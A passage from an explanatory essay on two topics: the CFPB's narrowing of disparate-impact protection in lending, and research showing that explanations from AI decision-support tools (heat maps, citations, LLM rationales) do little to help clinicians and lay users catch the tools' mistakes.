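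NCLC replies that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which is similar to the wording the Supreme Court interpreted when it first allowed such claims in employment. It also finds it implausible that regulators, courts and Congress all misread the Act for 50 years. The bureau adopted its proposal unaltered after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the change according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

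Courts may still disagree with the bureau. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to strike the rule down. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October. Courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a judge could allow a disparate-impact claim under the Act even if the rule stays in force.

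For now, protection against disparate impact depends on the type of loan and the state. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. However, the housing department proposed repealing its regulation on these claims in January 2026. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers may have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. Federal enforcement has retreated more widely. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August.

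Lenders must still tell refused applicants the reasons, since the bureau did not change that part of Regulation B. A credit card company that used the £30,000 rule would have to tell each refused applicant that her income was too low. But federal credit law would no longer require the company to justify refusing reliable borrowers in group B at three times the rate in group A, or to look for a rule that did less harm. Under the bureau's reading, an applicant who sued would have to prove that the company intended to disadvantage her group.

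Regulation B still forbids a lender from designing or applying neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic with the intention of helping or hurting people because of it. If an explanation method such as SHAP shows that a model relies heavily on postcodes, an investigator has a reason to ask why the lender included them. The investigator is more likely to find the answer in the lender's emails and in the development records that Selbst and Barocas want it to keep, because a model's weights contain no evidence of anyone's intentions.

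The same provision could cause problems for the targeted explainer. Under that policy, a regulator picks the variables that best predict group membership and adjusts their effect on scores to narrow a gap. A lender that did so voluntarily might be accused of using neutral variables to favour one group. Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap seems safer, though a critic could object to the purpose of that search too.

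Outcome testing also needs data that lenders may now collect less often. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a separate rule of 1 May 2026 on small-business loans. That rule dropped the planned reporting of prices and reasons for refusal, as well as the more detailed categories of race and ethnicity. Lenders can still compare outcomes across groups voluntarily, but if a lender does not, an applicant with an accurate refusal letter has no way to discover any gap between groups.

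## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

A doctor who sees a system's advice every day is better placed to judge it than someone with a single refusal letter, and an explanation might help her notice when the advice is wrong. American medical law relies on this. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

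- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

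Software that meets all four conditions is not a device, so its developer does not have to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends telling clinicians in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. But the guidance is not binding, and the four conditions do not include a minimum accuracy.

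One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and summarises its performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because clinicians cannot find out which information it uses, which variables most influenced a recommendation, or whether the test data were independent of the training data. If the developer disclosed all this, the program would apparently become exempt, though the disclosure would not change the accuracy of its advice.

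The FDA recognises that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, which it calls automation bias, and that they do so more when they have little time. It therefore still regulates software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alarms. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the agency's January revisions let companies sell more digital health products without prior review.

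### Clinicians with a biased model

In 2023 the medical journal JAMA published an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan testing whether clinicians reject bad AI advice when they can see its basis. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part online. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no advice for two patients, AI advice for six, and advice from an imaginary colleague for one.

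The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see an explanation with the AI's advice and 231 to see the advice alone. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the explanation as a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that the model relied on. Some models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, for example by training one to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

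Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In 1,000 diagnoses, the biased advice would reduce the number of correct ones from 730 to 617, and adding heat maps would raise it only to 639. That improvement was not statistically significant, so the heat maps may have had no effect or a modest benefit. Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

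Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the models. The experiment is good evidence that showing professionals the basis of bad advice may not stop them from following it. It doesn't test the American exemption directly, because software that analyses X-rays doesn't meet the exemption's first condition. The participants were also younger than average and had no real patients to treat.

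There appears to be no exact replication. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians making similar decisions, but gave none of them explanations. On questions that the model mostly got wrong, its advice lowered the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% (95% interval 47% to 75%) to 50% (36% to 65%). The intervals overlap, but the fall was statistically significant after accounting for differences between clinicians and between patients.

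The 2025 study also tried hiding the model's wrong predictions and telling clinicians that the model deferred to them. This restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it. The researchers knew which predictions to hide because they had the correct diagnoses, which a hospital would not have in advance.

Experience only partly protects people against wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the advice was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers did better, but their rate still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

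Someone who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists' final answer matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 cases, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

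Those 12 were at least three in ten of the correct diagnoses that the AI's mistakes could have spoiled. The pathologists ended with the right answer in 26 of the 120 cases and with a different wrong answer in one, so, counting those 12, they can have started with the right answer in at most 39. Across the whole trial, however, pathologists using the AI corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it.

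### Better decisions or just more agreement

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies in which people had to classify things, and measured effects as

(average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of scores.

People who had both AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people with AI advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the second difference is less than one percentage point.

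Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and the interval included zero. The benefit did not differ significantly between counterfactuals, similar examples and lists of important inputs.

A higher average score also doesn't show that people catch more mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by five points on the 80% of cases the AI gets right and falls by five on the other 20%, so their overall accuracy rises by three points even though they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

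*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, points out that most earlier studies used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised, so those people could improve simply by agreeing with it more. Bansal's team chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not measurably improve them further, and it led people to follow the advice more often even when it was wrong.

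A reanalysis, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), confirmed that the explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. It also found that following the AI too often was not the main reason people fell short of the best possible score. Which advice people follow matters more than how often they follow it. If an AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task, someone who follows it in a random 80% of cases will be right 68% of the time, while someone who follows it only in the 80% of cases where it is right will always be right.

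Newer experiments have found much the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations increased "appropriate reliance" (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

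Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and most also saw its explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when told how uncertain a prediction was.

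*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The reported statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, so the one-point drop is weak evidence that the explanation reduced accuracy.

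More agreement can still be useful when people trust an AI too little. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements and were right only 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without the AI. An explanation that persuaded them to follow the AI would have helped. But we would have to measure the AI's accuracy first to know that, because the same explanation would do harm if the AI were less accurate than the people using it.

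Most of the studies in Haag's analysis used post-hoc explanations, so they show little about interpretable models. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested such models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by asking people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its prices, while others used the same model as a black box. Seeing the calculation helped people predict the model's prices when it had few inputs. But people who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

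This result weakens the argument for Rudin's mandate that people can spot an interpretable model's mistakes as they use it, but it matters less for her other arguments. A defence lawyer with a week to study a three-rule list has more time to look for mistakes than someone pricing one apartment after another in an online experiment.

### Discriminatory advice

The person overseeing a system may also need to notice when its advice is discriminatory. Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues studied this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Participants identified a person's occupation from a short biography. They saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that highlighted the words the AI had relied on.

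People were more likely to override recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the explanation highlighted words that revealed the person's sex and had nothing to do with the job. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they tended to accept the AI's stereotyped mistakes. They were reacting to how acceptable the highlighted words looked, and neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

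Explanations of this kind can therefore expose crude discrimination, but they may make subtler forms look reasonable. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the JAMA experiment, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had missed heart failure in women. It might learn to rate women's risk as lower. A heat map centred on the heart would look sensible to a doctor, who would need figures for many women and men to discover the problem.

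### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In its experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Following a suggested route to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than finding a way through a large maze.

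The argument can be put as a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile if

c < e × d × L,

where c is the time it takes to check, e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, and L is how much time the person would give up to avoid acting on it.

Suppose a doctor thinks a system's advice is wrong 10% of the time and would spend an hour to avoid a mistake. If checking a source would reveal 80% of the mistakes, she should spend up to 4.8 minutes on it (0.1 × 0.8 × 60), so a guideline that takes two minutes to read is worth opening. If a heat map would reveal only 10% of the mistakes, she should spend at most 36 seconds on it. If checking an explanation takes as long as making the diagnosis herself, the explanation saves her no time, because she could make her own diagnosis and compare it with the system's.

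The rule may also explain why a more accurate system can make people careless. If the doctor comes to believe the advice is wrong only 2% of the time, opening the guideline is worth less than a minute of her time, and she will probably stop doing it. This fits Buijsman's example of recruiters who put in less effort when they used the more accurate system.

An explanation can cause harm if people take its presence as a sign that the advice is good. A doctor who does this will think the advice is less likely to be wrong, without having checked anything. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel mention research on this "halo effect", and Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models that explained their answers.

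Explanations can both help people avoid an AI's errors and encourage them to rely on it too much. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly reduced how often consulting the AI led people astray. But they also made people think the AI was more competent and more responsible for the result, which encouraged over-reliance and led more people astray.

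Of the explanations doctors commonly see, a cited document is usually much easier to check than a heat map. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It cites the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's details match their criteria and whether any expected information is missing. A doctor can compare the guidelines with the patient's file and has a good chance of noticing if the program has used an old test result.

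A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. If the lungs are highlighted, the model may have detected pneumonia or misclassified a harmless shadow, and the doctor has to read the X-ray herself to find out which. From the map alone, she can object only if it highlights something clearly irrelevant, and even then many clinicians in the JAMA experiment did not object. The map may also be wrong about which areas the model used.

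A citation lets a doctor check whether a study supports the program's recommendation, but not whether the program left out other studies that contradict it. The FDA's guidance addresses part of this problem by recommending that developers explain how they selected the studies and make the full reports available. In one of the guidance's examples, the FDA would regulate a program that ranks treatments for depression without providing those reports. Citations also help only if someone reads them, and a busy doctor may be reassured by a list of references that she never opens.

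### Weak explanations, little training and lay users

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments mostly show that poor explanations don't help untrained people. Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually fall short of what human oversight requires. On this view, the results are a reason to improve explanations rather than abandon them.

The objection about lay users fairly applies to many online experiments, including those by Marusich and Poursabzi-Sangdeh, but not to the medical ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from the heat map was not statistically significant. The clinicians in the JAMA experiment also treated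 the kind of patients it covered as part of their job, although radiologists might have understood the heat maps better.

Lack of training is harder to dismiss. The clinicians in the JAMA experiment saw AI advice on only six patients, and someone who used the same system for a year might learn to recognize a suspicious heat map. Haag's meta-analysis doesn't cover this kind of learning, because it excluded studies in which people received explanations after a task to help them with the next one. Long practice might make explanations useful, but a regulator would need evidence from people who had that practice.

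The complaint about weak explanations is the most persuasive, because the maze experiments show that people catch more mistakes when an explanation makes checking easy. The complaint does little to weaken the case against heat maps. It also means that a rule requiring "an explanation" is too vague, since either a checkable source or a heat map would satisfy it.

The same explanation can also affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and not confident, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't particularly enjoy thinking hard, but increased it among those who do. Perhaps the second group found reasons to believe the AI, but the result would need to be replicated before anyone designed a system around it.

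*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, found that explanations often increased trust in very good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, so explanations may help clinicians decide whether to use a system at all. But the review found that clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and that explanations sometimes made them accept more of the wrong ones.

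Some trials with positive results never give people a mistake to catch. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explained advice, but all the advice was correct. A trial like that can show whether explanations persuade clinicians to accept good advice, but not whether the clinicians would have rejected bad advice.

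The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to establish whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. A developer could test this directly by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many of them clinicians catch with and without the explanation. Planting them is necessary because a good system makes few mistakes of its own. The lung pathology trial had 120 such mistakes in more than 5,000 diagnoses.
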